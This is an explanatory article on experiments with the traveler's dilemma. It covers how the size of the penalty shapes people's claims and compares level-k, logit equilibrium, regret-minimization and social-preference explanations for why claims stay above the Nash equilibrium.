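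The low threshold gives Lucy a reason to avoid 2, but not to write 100. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Pete writes 100 and a 10 percent chance that he writes 2, she averages 3.80 from claiming 2, 90 from claiming 100 and 90.90 from claiming 99. Even if she thinks there is only a 3 percent chance that he writes 100 and that he otherwise writes 2, she averages 3.03 from claiming 99 and 2.06 from claiming 2. Common knowledge of rationality rules out even that 3 percent chance, but without that common knowledge, a selfish player can have good reason to claim high.

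## What people claim and how the penalty matters

The elimination argument ends at the lowest claim whether the penalty is 5 cents or 80 cents. But when people play the game for money, most of them claim close to the maximum if the penalty is small and end up close to the minimum if it is large.

### Ten rounds with changing partners

In the best-known experiment, C. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt had economics students play the game at the University of Virginia. They reported the results in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999). The students chose claims between 80 and 200 cents. The penalty was 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 80 cents, and in every case the only equilibrium was for both players to claim 80. According to Basu in *Scientific American*, the students received 6 dollars for taking part and kept whatever they earned in the game.

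Holt (2005) describes the procedure in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Each session had about 10 to 12 students, and the experimenters paired them at random at the start of each of ten rounds. Any two students therefore met about once and had little chance to develop an understanding.

With a penalty of 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 cents in the first round and approached 80 over the last four rounds. With a penalty of 50, they started somewhat higher and also fell towards 80. With penalties of 5 and 10, first-round claims averaged about 180, which is 100 cents above the equilibrium, and then rose slightly. Claims at the two middle penalties stayed mostly between 100 and 150, with no clear trend.

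| Penalty (cents) | Average claim, last three rounds | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 190 to 195 |
| 10 | 186 | 172 to 186 |
| 20 | 119 | 90 to 119 |
| 25 | 138 | 105 to 138 |
| 50 | 85 | 80 to 85 |
| 80 | 81 | 80 to 81 |

The table gives bounds on earnings, calculated from the average claims. The manager pays each pair a total of twice its lower claim, so average earnings equal the average of the lower claims and cannot exceed the average claim. For a given average claim, earnings are lowest if everyone writes either 80 or 200, and the lower bounds are calculated for that case.

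In equilibrium each student would have earned 80 cents a round. Students earned about 2.4 times that with a penalty of 5 cents, more than twice that with a penalty of 10, and from an eighth to nearly three quarters more than that with penalties of 20 and 25. With a penalty of 50 or 80, they earned almost nothing above the equilibrium payoff by the end.

Claims were higher with a penalty of 25 than with a penalty of 20, contrary to the general trend. The reversal may mean very little, because when a dozen people respond to one another, their claims can drift up or down together. Each average in the table therefore rests on far fewer independent observations than decisions. The stakes were also small, with a round seldom worth more than 2 dollars.

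Holt gives a classroom example of why the equilibrium claim can be a poor choice. Teams of two students played with a penalty of 10 cents, again with claims from 80 to 200. One team opened with 80 and found that its opponents had claimed 195. It then raised its claims and earned about 400 cents over four rounds. If it had kept claiming 80, it would have had the lower claim every time and earned 90 cents a round, or 360 in all. If it had claimed 200 every time, it would have paid the penalty in each round but still earned around 500.

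He also describes a Nobel laureate in economics who played an online version of the game against claims that law students had made in an earlier session. Those claims averaged around 180. The laureate made claims near 130 and earned about 25 percent less than the law student who had faced the same opposing claims.

### A single decision

People who play ten rounds can learn what others do, but Basu's travelers make their claims only once. Goeree and Holt had people play the game a single time in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). The 50 participants could claim between 180 and 300 cents, and the penalty was either 5 or 180 cents.

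When the penalty was 180, about 80 percent of people chose the lowest claim, and the average claim was 201. When it was 5, about 80 percent chose the highest claim, and the average was 280. Without practice, people's claims were near the equilibrium when the penalty was large and near the best joint outcome when it was small.

The averages imply that few people chose a claim in the middle of the range. With the large penalty, the fifth or so who did not claim 180 must have averaged around 285 for the overall average to reach 201. Anyone who claimed more than 180 received nothing against someone who claimed 180, and with four fifths of the others at the minimum, no higher claim could have earned more than about 96 cents on average. The minimum claim earned an average of 216 cents, because it earned 360 against anyone who claimed more.

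With the small penalty, by contrast, someone who claimed 180 could earn at most 185 cents, while someone who claimed 300 averaged at least 275. Averaged across all possible pairings, earnings come to about 263 cents per participant with the small penalty and about 184 with the large one, compared with 180 in equilibrium.

These two penalties lie at opposite extremes, so the experiment could not show how large a penalty must be before claims fall. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) used a more moderate penalty in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*. At the Claremont Colleges in California, 108 participants chose claims from 4 to 8 units in steps of 0.5, with a penalty of 1. They played without feedback and were paid for one randomly selected version of the game. When both players chose at the same time, the average claim was 5.94, close to the midpoint of the range, and 26 percent of participants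 chose the minimum, which is the equilibrium claim. That share is much larger than a small penalty usually produces, though most participants still claimed more than the minimum.

### Why risk dominance between the extremes fails to predict the collapse

If the travelers could make only the lowest or the highest claim, and the penalty *R* were smaller than the distance *s* between those claims, the game would be a stag hunt with a belief threshold of *R*/*s*. In both the Virginia experiment and Goeree and Holt's, *s* was 120, so the highest claim would be risk dominant for penalties below 60 and the lowest claim for penalties above 60.

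The table shows the average claims alongside this ratio. Because the experiments allowed different ranges of claims, the table puts each average on a scale from 0, the lowest allowed claim, to 100, the highest.

| Experiment | Penalty | *R*/*s* | Position of average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, last three rounds | 5 | 0.04 | 96 |
| Virginia, last three rounds | 10 | 0.08 | 88 |
| Virginia, last three rounds | 20 | 0.17 | 33 |
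| Virginia, last three rounds | 25 | 0.21 | 48 |
| Virginia, last three rounds | 50 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Virginia, last three rounds | 80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Goeree and Holt, one decision | 5 | 0.04 | 83 |
| Goeree and Holt, one decision | 180 | 1.50 | 18 |
| Claremont, one decision | 1 | 0.25 | 49 |

Goeree and Holt's results fit the two-claim game, since one of their penalties was far below 60 and the other far above it. The higher penalty, 180, exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest claims, which makes the two-claim game a prisoner's dilemma.

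Risk dominance does not explain the Virginia results. Claims had already dropped to the middle of the range at a penalty of 20, and by the last rounds they had collapsed at a penalty of 50. Yet at 50, claiming 200 was still risk dominant over claiming 80. A student who thought the other was equally likely to claim either amount would have expected an average of 115 cents from claiming 200 and 105 from claiming 80.

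The students could also write anything in between. Against a partner who writes 200, when the penalty is 50, every claim from 151 to 199 pays more than writing 200, and the best of them, 199, pays 249. When the penalty is 5, only the claims from 196 to 199 pay more than writing 200, and the best pays 204. The larger penalty also hurts the partner more. If the other student writes 160, the partner who wrote 200 receives 110 when the penalty is 50 and 155 when it is 5.

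A high claim is risk dominant only over claims that are more than 2*R* below it. At a penalty of 50, that distance is 100 cents, so a claim of 200 is risk dominant only over claims below 100. Once claims have slipped to 180, they are not risk dominant over any lower claim, because the lowest possible claim is 80. Students could move from 200 to 80 by ten or twenty cents at a time, and at each of these short distances the lower claim was the better or the safer choice. Ramírez and colleagues distinguish this local undercutting from the global choice between high and low claims, and local undercutting decided the outcome at a penalty of 50.

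At a penalty of 5, the required distance is only 10 cents, so a claim of 180 is risk dominant over every claim below 170. A lower claim looks safer to a student only if they expect claims to differ very little.

Intermediate claims therefore explain why the two-claim game makes high claims look more stable than they are, but they do not by themselves bring claims down. The students with penalties of 5 and 10 had the same claims to choose from, and they too could profit by undercutting a matching claim by a cent, yet their claims rose. Undercutting by a cent gains *R* − 1, which is 4 cents at a penalty of 5 and 49 cents at a penalty of 50. The students' choices evidently depended on the size of this gain, whereas Nash equilibrium depends only on whether it is positive.

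A larger penalty changes what Lucy earns from each claim and what she expects Pete to do. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca separated these two effects by varying each player's penalty and bonus independently. Changing a player's own amount accounted for the whole effect of changing both players' amounts at once. Raising the other player's amount significantly lowered claims when the player's own amount was low. People seem to anticipate that a partner with more to gain will undercut them, but their own potential gains and losses affect their claims more.

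### Game theorists and lecture audiences

Students may claim high because they haven't worked out the argument for undercutting. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) tested people who certainly had. They invited members of the Game Theory Society to play Basu's original game, with claims from 2 to 100 dollars and a penalty of 2, and 51 entered. Each submitted either one claim or several claims with a probability for each, along with a belief about the average strategy of the others. The organizers matched every entry against all 50 others.

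Of the 51 entrants, 45 submitted a single number. Basu reports in Scientific American that three of them wrote 2, ten wrote 100, and 23 wrote a number from 95 to 99. *Iterated Regret Minimization* lists another five who chose from 90 to 94, which leaves four who chose from 3 to 89. Writing 100 is odd because 99 weakly dominates it, as every entrant must have known.

The best claim was 97, which earned an average of 85.09 dollars against the field. The worst was 2, which earned 3.92. Each entrant who wrote 2 earned 4 dollars against each of 48 opponents and 2 dollars against each of the two others who had also written 2, for a total of 196 dollars over 50 matches. Even these entrants earned almost twice the 2 dollars they would have averaged if everyone had played the equilibrium, because most of their opponents claimed more than 2.

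Becker and colleagues found from the entrants' stated beliefs that very few expected the equilibrium. Most expected high claims and wrote high claims themselves, so they were not being generous to opponents they expected to write 2. A number in the upper 90s is close to the best response when the opponent is expected to claim a high number.

The organizers drew one entrant at random and paid that person 20 dollars for every dollar of average payoff, which came to 1,700 dollars for the winner. Each entrant had a 1 in 51 chance of being drawn, so an extra dollar of average payoff was worth about 39 cents in expectation. Writing 97 instead of 2 was worth about 32 dollars in expectation, but the difference between 97 and 98 was worth very little. The exact numbers near the top are therefore probably weaker evidence of how the experts reasoned than the fact that 33 of the 51 wrote 95 or more.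 The entrants also volunteered for a contest about a famous paradox, so they may not be typical even of game theorists.

Ariel Rubinstein, in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, studied a much larger and more varied group and timed their answers. Between 2002 and 2004, he asked people who were about to attend one of his lectures to answer questions online. In the traveler's dilemma question, they chose a hypothetical whole-dollar amount from 180 to 300, with a penalty of 5. About 2,500 people from seven countries responded. Basu reports that 55 percent chose 300 and fewer than one in seven chose 180, with similar results across countries.

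Rubinstein hypothesized that different answers come from different kinds of thinking. He regarded 300 as a spontaneous emotional response, 295 to 299 as the product of strategic reasoning, and 181 to 294 as more or less random. People who chose 180 might have worked out the equilibrium or already known it. Those who chose 295 to 299 took 96 seconds on average, compared with about 70 for those who chose 300 or 181 to 294. The extra time fits the idea that people who undercut slightly had thought harder. Response times don't distinguish the emotional answers from the random ones, since both took about equally long.

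The high claims in the survey do not seem to come from careless answers, even though respondents were not paid. Goeree and Holt's participants faced the same range and penalty, in cents they could take home, and about 80 percent of them chose the maximum. Rubinstein's respondents may have chosen it less often partly because they had signed up for a lecture on game theory and Nash, and a few of them probably knew the textbook answer.

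Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, remarked that the equilibrium players can claim to be "victims" of game theory because they would do poorly against a randomly chosen respondent. Morone and Morone (2012), in *Individual and Group Behaviours in the Traveller's Dilemma*, quote this remark and his figure of 13 percent for their share. Given the shares of respondents who claimed 180 and 300, a respondent who wrote 180 would average about 184 imaginary dollars. One who wrote 300 would average at least 244, even if everyone who claimed an amount in between had written 181.

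### Pairs against individuals

Firms, governments and committees often decide jointly, and two people might spot the undercutting argument more readily together than either would alone. Morone and Morone compared pairs with individuals at the University of Bari in 2008. Students claimed between 40 and 200 units, with 100 units worth one euro, for ten rounds against changing opponents. The penalty was 2, 25 or 40 units. In some sessions each student decided alone, while in others two students who did not know each other's identity agreed on a claim by computer and played against other pairs.

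| Penalty | Median first claim, individuals | Median first claim, pairs | Trend per round, individuals | Trend per round, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5 | 65 | +3.8 | +6.2 |
| 25 | 124.5 | 58.5 | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| 40 | 118.5 | 64 | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Pairs made much lower opening claims than individuals at every penalty, and the difference was statistically significant. After that, both groups' claims rose when the penalty was small and fell when it was large, as in Virginia. With a penalty of 25, individuals' claims gradually rose while pairs' claims fell, so deciding in pairs seems to lower the penalty at which claims fall rather than rise.

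Pairs that faced the smallest penalty never converged on one pattern of play. Their median claim rose towards 200, but about 40 percent of the pairs kept claiming close to the minimum, and the rest switched between low and high claims from one round to the next.

Holt's classroom game also suggests that teams claim less than individuals. His teams of two averaged 137 cents in the first round, while students who decided alone in the Virginia experiment averaged about 180 with the same penalty. The comparison is loose because the teams were taking a course that used such games.

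Morone and Morone conclude that groups behave more rationally, meaning closer to the equilibrium, but in this game such play can earn less. When the penalty is 2, a pair that claims 65 can earn at most 67 and also limits what its opponents earn. Two pairs that both claim 65 receive 65 each, while two individuals who both claim 99.5 receive about half as much again. Pairs may well be better at seeing that a claim can be undercut, but they earn less when their opponents see it too.

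Among individuals in Bari, the size of the penalty made no significant difference to first-round claims, and the median claim was lowest where the penalty was smallest. In Virginia, and in Goeree and Holt's single decision, by contrast, the penalty mattered from the start. Morone and Morone ran each combination of penalty and decision-maker only once, with 20 individuals or 20 pairs, so differences between the groups of participants could explain some of this disagreement. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between pairs and individuals, although that gap appeared at all three penalties.

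The same experimenters tested whether people would claim more if the lost object had a known value, as it does in Basu's story, where the travelers know what they paid. They first had 40 students do an unrelated task in which half earned 200 units and half earned 40. Those with 40 took their money and left. The other 20 went to a new laboratory, where they had to claim their earnings by playing the traveler's dilemma. The highest claim allowed was 200, which was also the amount each of them had earned.

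Morone and Morone expected this to draw claims towards 200, but median first-round claims were lower than those of individuals who had played without any earlier task, at 42, 100 and 100.5 for penalties of 2, 25 and 40. With the penalty of 2, claims then rose by almost 10 units a round. The students may have been more cautious with money they already thought of as theirs, or the half of the recruits whom the experimenters kept may have differed from the other participants.

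## Why claims stay high

Game theorists who know the undercutting argument still claim amounts in the 90s, and a larger penalty lowers claims even though it leaves that argument unchanged. The simplest candidate explanation for both findings is that each traveler is unsure what the other will write.

### A partner who might claim anything

Suppose Lucy thinks Pete is equally likely to make any of the allowed claims, the highest of which is *M*. If she raises her own claim from *n* to *n* + 1, her payoff

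- rises by 1 if Pete claims more than *n* + 1,
- falls by *R* − 1 if he claims exactly *n* + 1, because she gives up the bonus and only matches him,
- falls by *R* if he claims exactly *n*, because she turns a match into a penalty,
- stays the same if he claims less than *n*.

There are *M* − *n* − 1 claims above *n* + 1, so the changes add up to

(*M* − *n* − 1) − (*R* − 1) − *R* = *M* − *n* − 2*R*.

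The total is positive as long as *n* is below *M* − 2*R*, and zero when *n* equals *M* − 2*R*. Lucy's best claim is therefore *M* − 2*R* or *M* − 2*R* + 1, which pay the same. If *M* − 2*R* is below the lowest claim allowed, she should make the lowest claim.

In the Virginia experiment, where students claimed between 80 and 200 cents, this gives a different best claim for each penalty.

| Penalty (cents) | Best claim against a random partner | Observed average, last three rounds |
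|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 195 |
| 10 | 180 | 186 |
| 20 | 160 | 119 |
| 25 | 150 | 138 |
| 50 | 100 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 |

The formula's predictions differ from the observed average claims by about 13 cents on average, compared with 54 cents for the Nash equilibrium of 80. The largest error, 41 cents, is at the penalty of 20, where claims were lower than at 25. A model in which claims always fall as the penalty rises cannot reproduce that reversal.

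The formula also comes close when people decide only once. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, with claims from 180 to 300, it gives 290 for the small penalty, where the average claim was 280, and 180 for the large penalty, where the average was 201. In the Claremont experiment, with claims from 4 to 8 and a penalty of 1, it gives 6, and the average was 5.94. In Basu's original game it gives 96 or 97, and a claim of 97 earned the most against the game theorists.

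### Levels of reasoning

A player who best responds to a random partner has reasoned one step. The level-*k* model, which economists developed in the 1990s, extends this to any number of steps. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players choose at random, level 1 claims *M* − 2*R* and each further level claims one less. With a penalty of 5 in the Virginia game, levels 1, 2 and 3 claim 190, 189 and 188.

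The model depends heavily on what level 0 does. If level 0 writes the highest claim, *M*, then level *k* claims *M* − *k*, because undercutting a known claim by one is best whatever the penalty. On this assumption, the game theorists who wrote 95 to 99 had reasoned between one and five steps. But because the penalty has no effect, this version of the model cannot explain the Virginia results.

Tong (2020), in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics*, reports an experiment, run with David Freeman, that tested which claim people start reasoning from. Sixty students at Simon Fraser University played 30 rounds without feedback. The lowest and highest allowed claims changed from round to round, and the penalty was 5 or 20. People respond differently to these changes depending on whether they start from the highest claim, the middle one or a random one, so Tong and Freeman could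 estimate each student's starting point.

They classified 27 percent of the students as playing the Nash equilibrium, though some of these may just have picked the lowest number. Another 33 percent reasoned for a limited number of steps, and 40 percent did not reason strategically. Of those who reasoned for a few steps, 55 percent started from the highest claim. Only one student's claims fitted a random starting point.

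The best reply to a random partner therefore predicts averages well but doesn't describe how individuals think. The students' claims spiked at exactly the lowest claim (19 percent of all claims), the highest (21 percent) and the middle of the range (6 percent). When some people claim the highest amount and others the lowest, the group's average can be an amount that few of them would choose.

### Errors that depend on their cost

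Another approach assumes that people usually find the better claims but make mistakes, and make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The logit choice rule puts this into a formula. Let π(*n*) be the average payoff from claiming *n*, given what a player believes about the partner. The probability of claiming *n* is

P(*n*) = exp(π(*n*)/μ) / Σ exp(π(*m*)/μ),

where the sum runs over every allowed claim *m*, and μ is an error rate above zero. The odds of one claim against another depend only on the difference between their payoffs, divided by μ. As μ approaches zero, the player almost always makes the best claim. When μ is very large, the player chooses almost at random.

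The rule turns beliefs about the partner into probabilities for one's own claim. In a logit equilibrium, the rule gives back the same probabilities that players believe. Each player makes errors, expects the partner to make them too, and is right about how often. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the wider family of such models, called quantal response equilibrium, in 1995.

Holt reports an error rate of 8.3 cents for the Virginia data, with a standard error of 0.5. At that rate, if one claim earns 8.3 cents less than another, people make it about 37 percent as often. If a student is certain that the partner will write 80, any higher claim costs the student the penalty.

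With a penalty of 80 cents, the odds are about 15,000 to 1 in favour of 80 over any particular higher claim, and the student writes one of the 120 higher claims less than 1 percent of the time. With a penalty of 5 cents, the odds are less than 2 to 1. There are so many higher claims that the student writes one of them more than 98 percent of the time, and the average claim is about 140.

If partners now expect claims spread almost evenly from 80 to 200, a claim of 80 earns about 85 cents on average and a claim of 190 about 135. With that 50-cent difference, a player is over 400 times as likely to claim 190 as 80. The error that first raised claims lost a player little money, but the responses to it make the old equilibrium claim much less profitable than a high one. With a penalty of 50, the same even spread doesn't push claims up. A claim of 80 earns about 130 cents, only 2 cents less than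 the best claim, while a claim of 200 earns about 90.

Holt works through the process for a penalty of 10 and an error rate of 10, with claims in steps of ten cents. A player who is sure the partner will write 80 claims 133 on average. A player who expects that pattern of claims averages 166, and within two more rounds the average settles at 178. It settles near 80 instead if either the penalty is raised to 50 or the error rate is lowered to 1, with the other held at 10.

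Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2002), in *The Logit Equilibrium*, show that errors too small to matter much for one person's choice can move a group's choices far from equilibrium. Errors often cancel out when the equilibrium is in the middle of the range of possible choices. In the traveler's dilemma, the equilibrium is the lowest possible claim, so every error is upward, and the partner's best response to an upward error is to claim more.

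Holt's outdoor class is one example. After ten rounds with a penalty of 10, the teams' claims still ranged from 110 to 200, with an average of 146. He suggests that if everyone had settled on 150, the teams would have started to undercut it. The claims varied so much, however, that teams could not tell which one to undercut. The same teams then played ten rounds with a penalty of 50, and their claims dropped to 80 after the first several rounds.

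### How well the logit equilibrium fits

With an error rate of 8.3 and any claim from 80 to 200 cents allowed, the logit equilibrium predicts average claims of 183, 174, 149, 133, 95 and 88 for the six Virginia penalties. These predictions miss the observed averages by about 13 cents, the same as the best reply to a random partner, and the worst miss is again at the penalty of 20. Both theories' predictions are too low by at least 5 cents at the two smallest penalties, where claims kept rising.

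These data alone give little reason to prefer the logit equilibrium to the simpler formula, which doesn't need an estimated error rate. But the logit equilibrium did better in a game it had not been fitted to. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe an experiment in which two firms set prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit. The other firm had to match that price and sold only 0.2 units in one version of the game and 0.8 in the second. Each firm gained by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium in both versions was for both firms to charge 60.

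The researchers took the error rate from the Virginia traveler's dilemma and used it unchanged.

| Share sold by the higher-priced firm | Nash equilibrium | Level 1 | Logit equilibrium | Observed average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 90 | 78 | just under 70 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 133 | 128 | 121 |

The level-1 figures are best replies to a random price. In the more competitive version, first-round prices averaged 88, close to level 1, but fell as participants learned how often others cut their prices. Level-*k* thinking describes first choices better, while the logit equilibrium describes the choices experienced players settle on. However, the error rate might not carry over to a very different group, because the experimenters drew participants from the same pool as in the traveler's dilemma and matched them in the same way.

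The equilibrium assumption in quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is harder to defend when people play only once. They have had no chance to learn how others err, so their beliefs need not match what others do. For single decisions, Goeree and Holt developed a model of noisy introspection, in which a player reasons about what the other thinks, what the other thinks the player thinks and so on, with more error at each step.

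### Regret

Lucy might also judge a claim by how much she could regret it. In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass define a claim's regret as the difference between what it pays and what the best claim would have paid, given Pete's claim. They suppose that each player picks a claim whose largest possible regret is smallest. Lucy can follow this rule without assigning probabilities to Pete's claims.

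In the original game, the penalty is 2. If Lucy writes 97 and Pete writes 90, she gets 88 but could have had 91 by writing 89, so her regret is 3. If he writes 100, she gets 99 but could have had 101 by writing 99, so her regret is 2. The largest possible regret from a claim of 97 is 3, as it is for 96, 98, 99 and 100. Lower claims can cause more regret, up to 4 for a claim of 95 and 97 for a claim of 2. The first round therefore leaves only the claims from 96 to 100.

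In the second round, Lucy assumes that Pete has reached the same conclusion. Both now consider only these five claims.

| Lucy's claim | Pete 96 | Pete 97 | Pete 98 | Pete 99 | Pete 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the original game, only a claim of 97 survives, which is also the claim that did best against the game theorists. For a larger penalty *R*, the first round leaves the claims from 100 − 2*R* upward, and the second leaves only 100 − 2*R* + 1. At penalties of about 50, the surviving claim is at the bottom of the range. The method thus reproduces the effect of the penalty on claims.

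Halpern and Pass point out an odd feature of iterated regret minimization. If Lucy knew that Pete would write 97, she should write 96. They answer that neither player knows what the other will write. In their account, a player mostly assumes nothing about the other, but gives a tiny weight to the other being a regret minimizer, a far smaller weight to the other expecting the player to be one, and so on. The later rounds only break ties among claims that were equally good in the first.

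That answer makes the method consistent, but it leaves out most of what people do. It predicts the same claim for everybody, whereas ten of the game theorists claimed 100 and three claimed 2. It also doesn't account for experience, since a student who has seen partners claim around 180 for nine rounds has the same largest possible regret as one who has seen no claims.

Regret minimization is also hard to distinguish from level-1 reasoning, which picks the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. In the Virginia game, minimizing regret leads to claims of 191, 181, 161, 151, 101 and 81 for the six penalties, each one cent above the level-1 claim. García-Pola (2020), in *Do people minimize regret in strategic situations?*, found that the two theories agree in a surprisingly large number of games that experimenters had used, and designed new games in which they differ. No one systematically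 minimized regret in those games or in data from an earlier experiment.

### Regard for the other traveler

In Scientific American, Basu suggests that many people write 100 because they don't want to let a fellow traveler down for the sake of one dollar. How far this could go depends on how much they care. Suppose Lucy values each dollar of Pete's at *w* dollars of her own. If both are writing the same claim and she undercuts by a dollar, she gains *R* − 1 and he loses *R* + 1. She will refrain if *w* is at least

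(*R* − 1) / (*R* + 1).

With a penalty of 2, she needs to value Pete's dollar a third as much as her own. The fraction rises to two thirds with a penalty of 5 and 0.96 with a penalty of 50. Concern for the other player could therefore produce high claims when the penalty is small and low claims when it is large, even if players make no errors and face no uncertainty.

The experiment by Becchetti and colleagues helps separate concern for the other player from self-interest because it set each player's bonus and penalty independently. If only Pete's amount rises, undercutting hurts him more and gains Lucy nothing extra, so if she cares about him, she has more reason to keep her claim high. Instead, when the other player's amount was higher, participants claimed less if their own amount was low, and their claims did not differ significantly if their own amount was high. Neither result is what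 we would expect from concern for the other player.

Risk aversion largely explained how participants' choices shifted between versions. A higher claim risks a larger loss when the penalty is large, so people who dislike risk have more reason to avoid it. Becchetti and colleagues also found that when the two players' amounts differed, the claims participants expected did not match the claims people made. This conflicts with the logit equilibrium, in which expectations are correct.

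*Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2017) tested risk and concern for others more directly. Students in Toulouse played for either gains or losses, with a penalty of 3 euros. In the gains version, they claimed between 3 and 8 euros. In the losses version, they first received 11 euros in cash and then chose how much to give back, with claims from −8 to −3. The possible final amounts were the same in both versions, so a player who cared only about those amounts would play both the same way.

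In the early rounds, claims were up to 1.42 euros, or 42 percent, higher in the loss version. They later fell towards the minimum in both versions, as one would expect when the penalty is so large relative to the range of claims. Even against a partner who claimed at random, the best claim in the gain version would be the minimum.

Ispano and Schwardmann then measured possible causes in separate individual tasks. Participants took more risks over losses and made more mistakes in strategic reasoning, and both tendencies were associated with higher claims in the traveler's dilemma. The amount participants gave when dividing money with a stranger did not differ between gains and losses and did not predict their claims, which suggests that generosity is not the main reason for high claims.

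### Reasoning ability and comprehension

Students might make high claims either because they want both players to do well or because they have not thought about undercutting. Baader and Vostroknutov (2017), in *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma*, tried to distinguish these explanations with 118 students at Maastricht University, 54 from economics and business and 64 from other subjects. Each student played the traveler's dilemma once, with claims from 10 to 100 tokens and a penalty of 10.

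They then chose between ways of dividing money among three people, as the person in the middle. The last task was Race to 15. Two players take turns moving one, two or three places, and the first to reach 15 wins. A player who lands on 3, 7 and 11 is sure to win, so the game tests whether people can reason backward from the end and doesn't require them to guess what others believe.

Economics students did better in the race. In the division tasks, most of them chose the largest total, while most other students chose the option that was best for the person who got the least. More than half of the other students claimed the maximum of 100 in the traveler's dilemma, compared with 30 percent of the economics students.

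The economists preferred large totals but did not make the claim that gives the largest total. Instead, about half of them made claims that fit an equilibrium in which players are unsure of each other's preferences and some partners may want to claim 100. Baader and Vostroknutov conclude that strategy explains these cooperative-looking claims better than concern for the partner does. The non-economists' claims were consistent with a wish to help the worst-off player but showed little sign of strategic thinking.

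The differences between first-year and third-year students did not suggest that studying economics had changed them. But men made up 63 percent of the economists and 37 percent of the others, and the experimenters did not assign ability or preferences, so the comparison between economists and others cannot establish cause.

Some people may not understand the rules. The first chapter of Tong's thesis, written with Freeman and two others, measured misunderstanding in a task without a partner. Participants earned a small amount each minute and could switch once to a second task. Switching in minute 22 paid 7 dollars, while switching earlier paid 20 cents and ruled out the 7 dollars. The instructions stated all this, yet nearly half of the participants who received ordinary instructions and a quiz without answers switched too early.

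Paying for correct quiz answers, repeating the instructions and adding a paper copy each removed about half of these mistakes. Nobody else's money was at stake, so neither generosity nor guesses about a partner could have caused them. Tong and her co-authors did not run this test with the traveler's dilemma, but its payoff rule is at least as complicated, and a student who misunderstands the bonus may well write the highest number. Some of the 40 percent whom Tong and Freeman classified as non-strategic could have misunderstood it.

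### Explaining the experts and the penalty together

Misunderstanding and poor reasoning may explain why many students write the maximum, but they cannot explain why game theorists claim high. Concern for others could explain why ten game theorists wrote 100, but the 23 who wrote 95 to 99 were willing to undercut the other player. All of them could have expected some other people to claim high, for whatever reason.

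A small number of high claimers is enough to affect everyone else. Suppose a share *q* of students in the Virginia game always write 200 and the rest write 80. A selfish student earns more on average from 199 than from 80 if

*q* > *R* / (119 + *R*).

The share has to exceed 4 percent at a penalty of 5, 8 percent at 10, 14 percent at 20, 17 percent at 25, 30 percent at 50 and 40 percent at 80. In Tong and Freeman's experiment, 21 percent of claims were at the maximum, a share that would make 199 the better of the two at a penalty of 25 but not at 50. In Virginia, claims collapsed somewhere between those two penalties. The match is rough because the calculation allows only two kinds of partner, but it shows how the same small share of high claimers can support high claims at one penalty and not at another.

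In Basu's original game, if just over 2 percent of players always claim 100, a selfish player does better by claiming 99 than 2, even if everyone else claims 2. Among game theorists who submitted a single number, 22 percent wrote 100, so the others could claim in the 90s for purely selfish reasons.

Ordinary error has the same effect. If players in the original game have an error rate of one dollar, they make a claim that earns a dollar less than another about 37 percent as often, and the average claim in the logit equilibrium is about 95. Such errors are small compared with the 98 dollars between the lowest and highest claims. People could therefore be quite good at the game and still make claims near the maximum because they expect each other to make errors.

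### Basu's complaint about fitted models

Basu criticises this kind of work in Scientific American. He says some economists make unrealistic assumptions and then derive the observed behaviour from complicated models, which give "less and less insight" as they grow more convoluted to fit the data.

The complaint has some force, because the effect of the penalty is easy to reproduce, and the two models described here were both developed after the experiments they explain. Velu and Iyer (2008), in *The Rationality of Irrationality for Managers*, assume that a player's beliefs about the partner depend on how much each claim can earn. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* uses a different definition of equilibrium. When claims can range from 180 to 300, it predicts claims of 296 or 297 for a small penalty and 180 for a large one.

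A model can also allow too many outcomes to predict which will occur. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) lets players settle for their second-best choice. With a penalty of 2, a player does best by undercutting the other's claim by a dollar, and matching it ties for second. The model therefore allows both players to make the same high claim, but it also allows them to make the same low one. Selecting among these outcomes requires a further theory.

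Philip Haile and two co-authors made a similar objection to quantal response equilibrium in 2008. They showed that its most general form can fit any behaviour in any game, because errors can differ from option to option and occasionally give a bad choice a large boost. Goeree and colleagues reply that almost nobody uses the model in that form. Researchers usually assume that the errors for every option come independently from the same distribution. The model then predicts that players are always more likely to choose a better option than a worse one, which data can contradict.

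In the traveler's dilemma, logit equilibrium predicts that players will choose the maximum claim less often than the claim one below it, because the lower claim weakly dominates the maximum. But about 80 percent of Goeree and Holt's participants chose the maximum when the penalty was small, and Tong and Freeman also found a spike at the maximum. The model explains where claims cluster and how the cluster moves with the penalty, but not why the highest number itself attracts players.

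The price experiment is the better answer to Basu, because one number estimated from the traveler's dilemma predicted behaviour in a game with different payoffs. A model fitted only to past choices would have no reason to succeed there. The model also suggests an answer to Basu's question of why the game theorists all expected one another to choose high numbers. They only had to expect others to make errors that cost them little.

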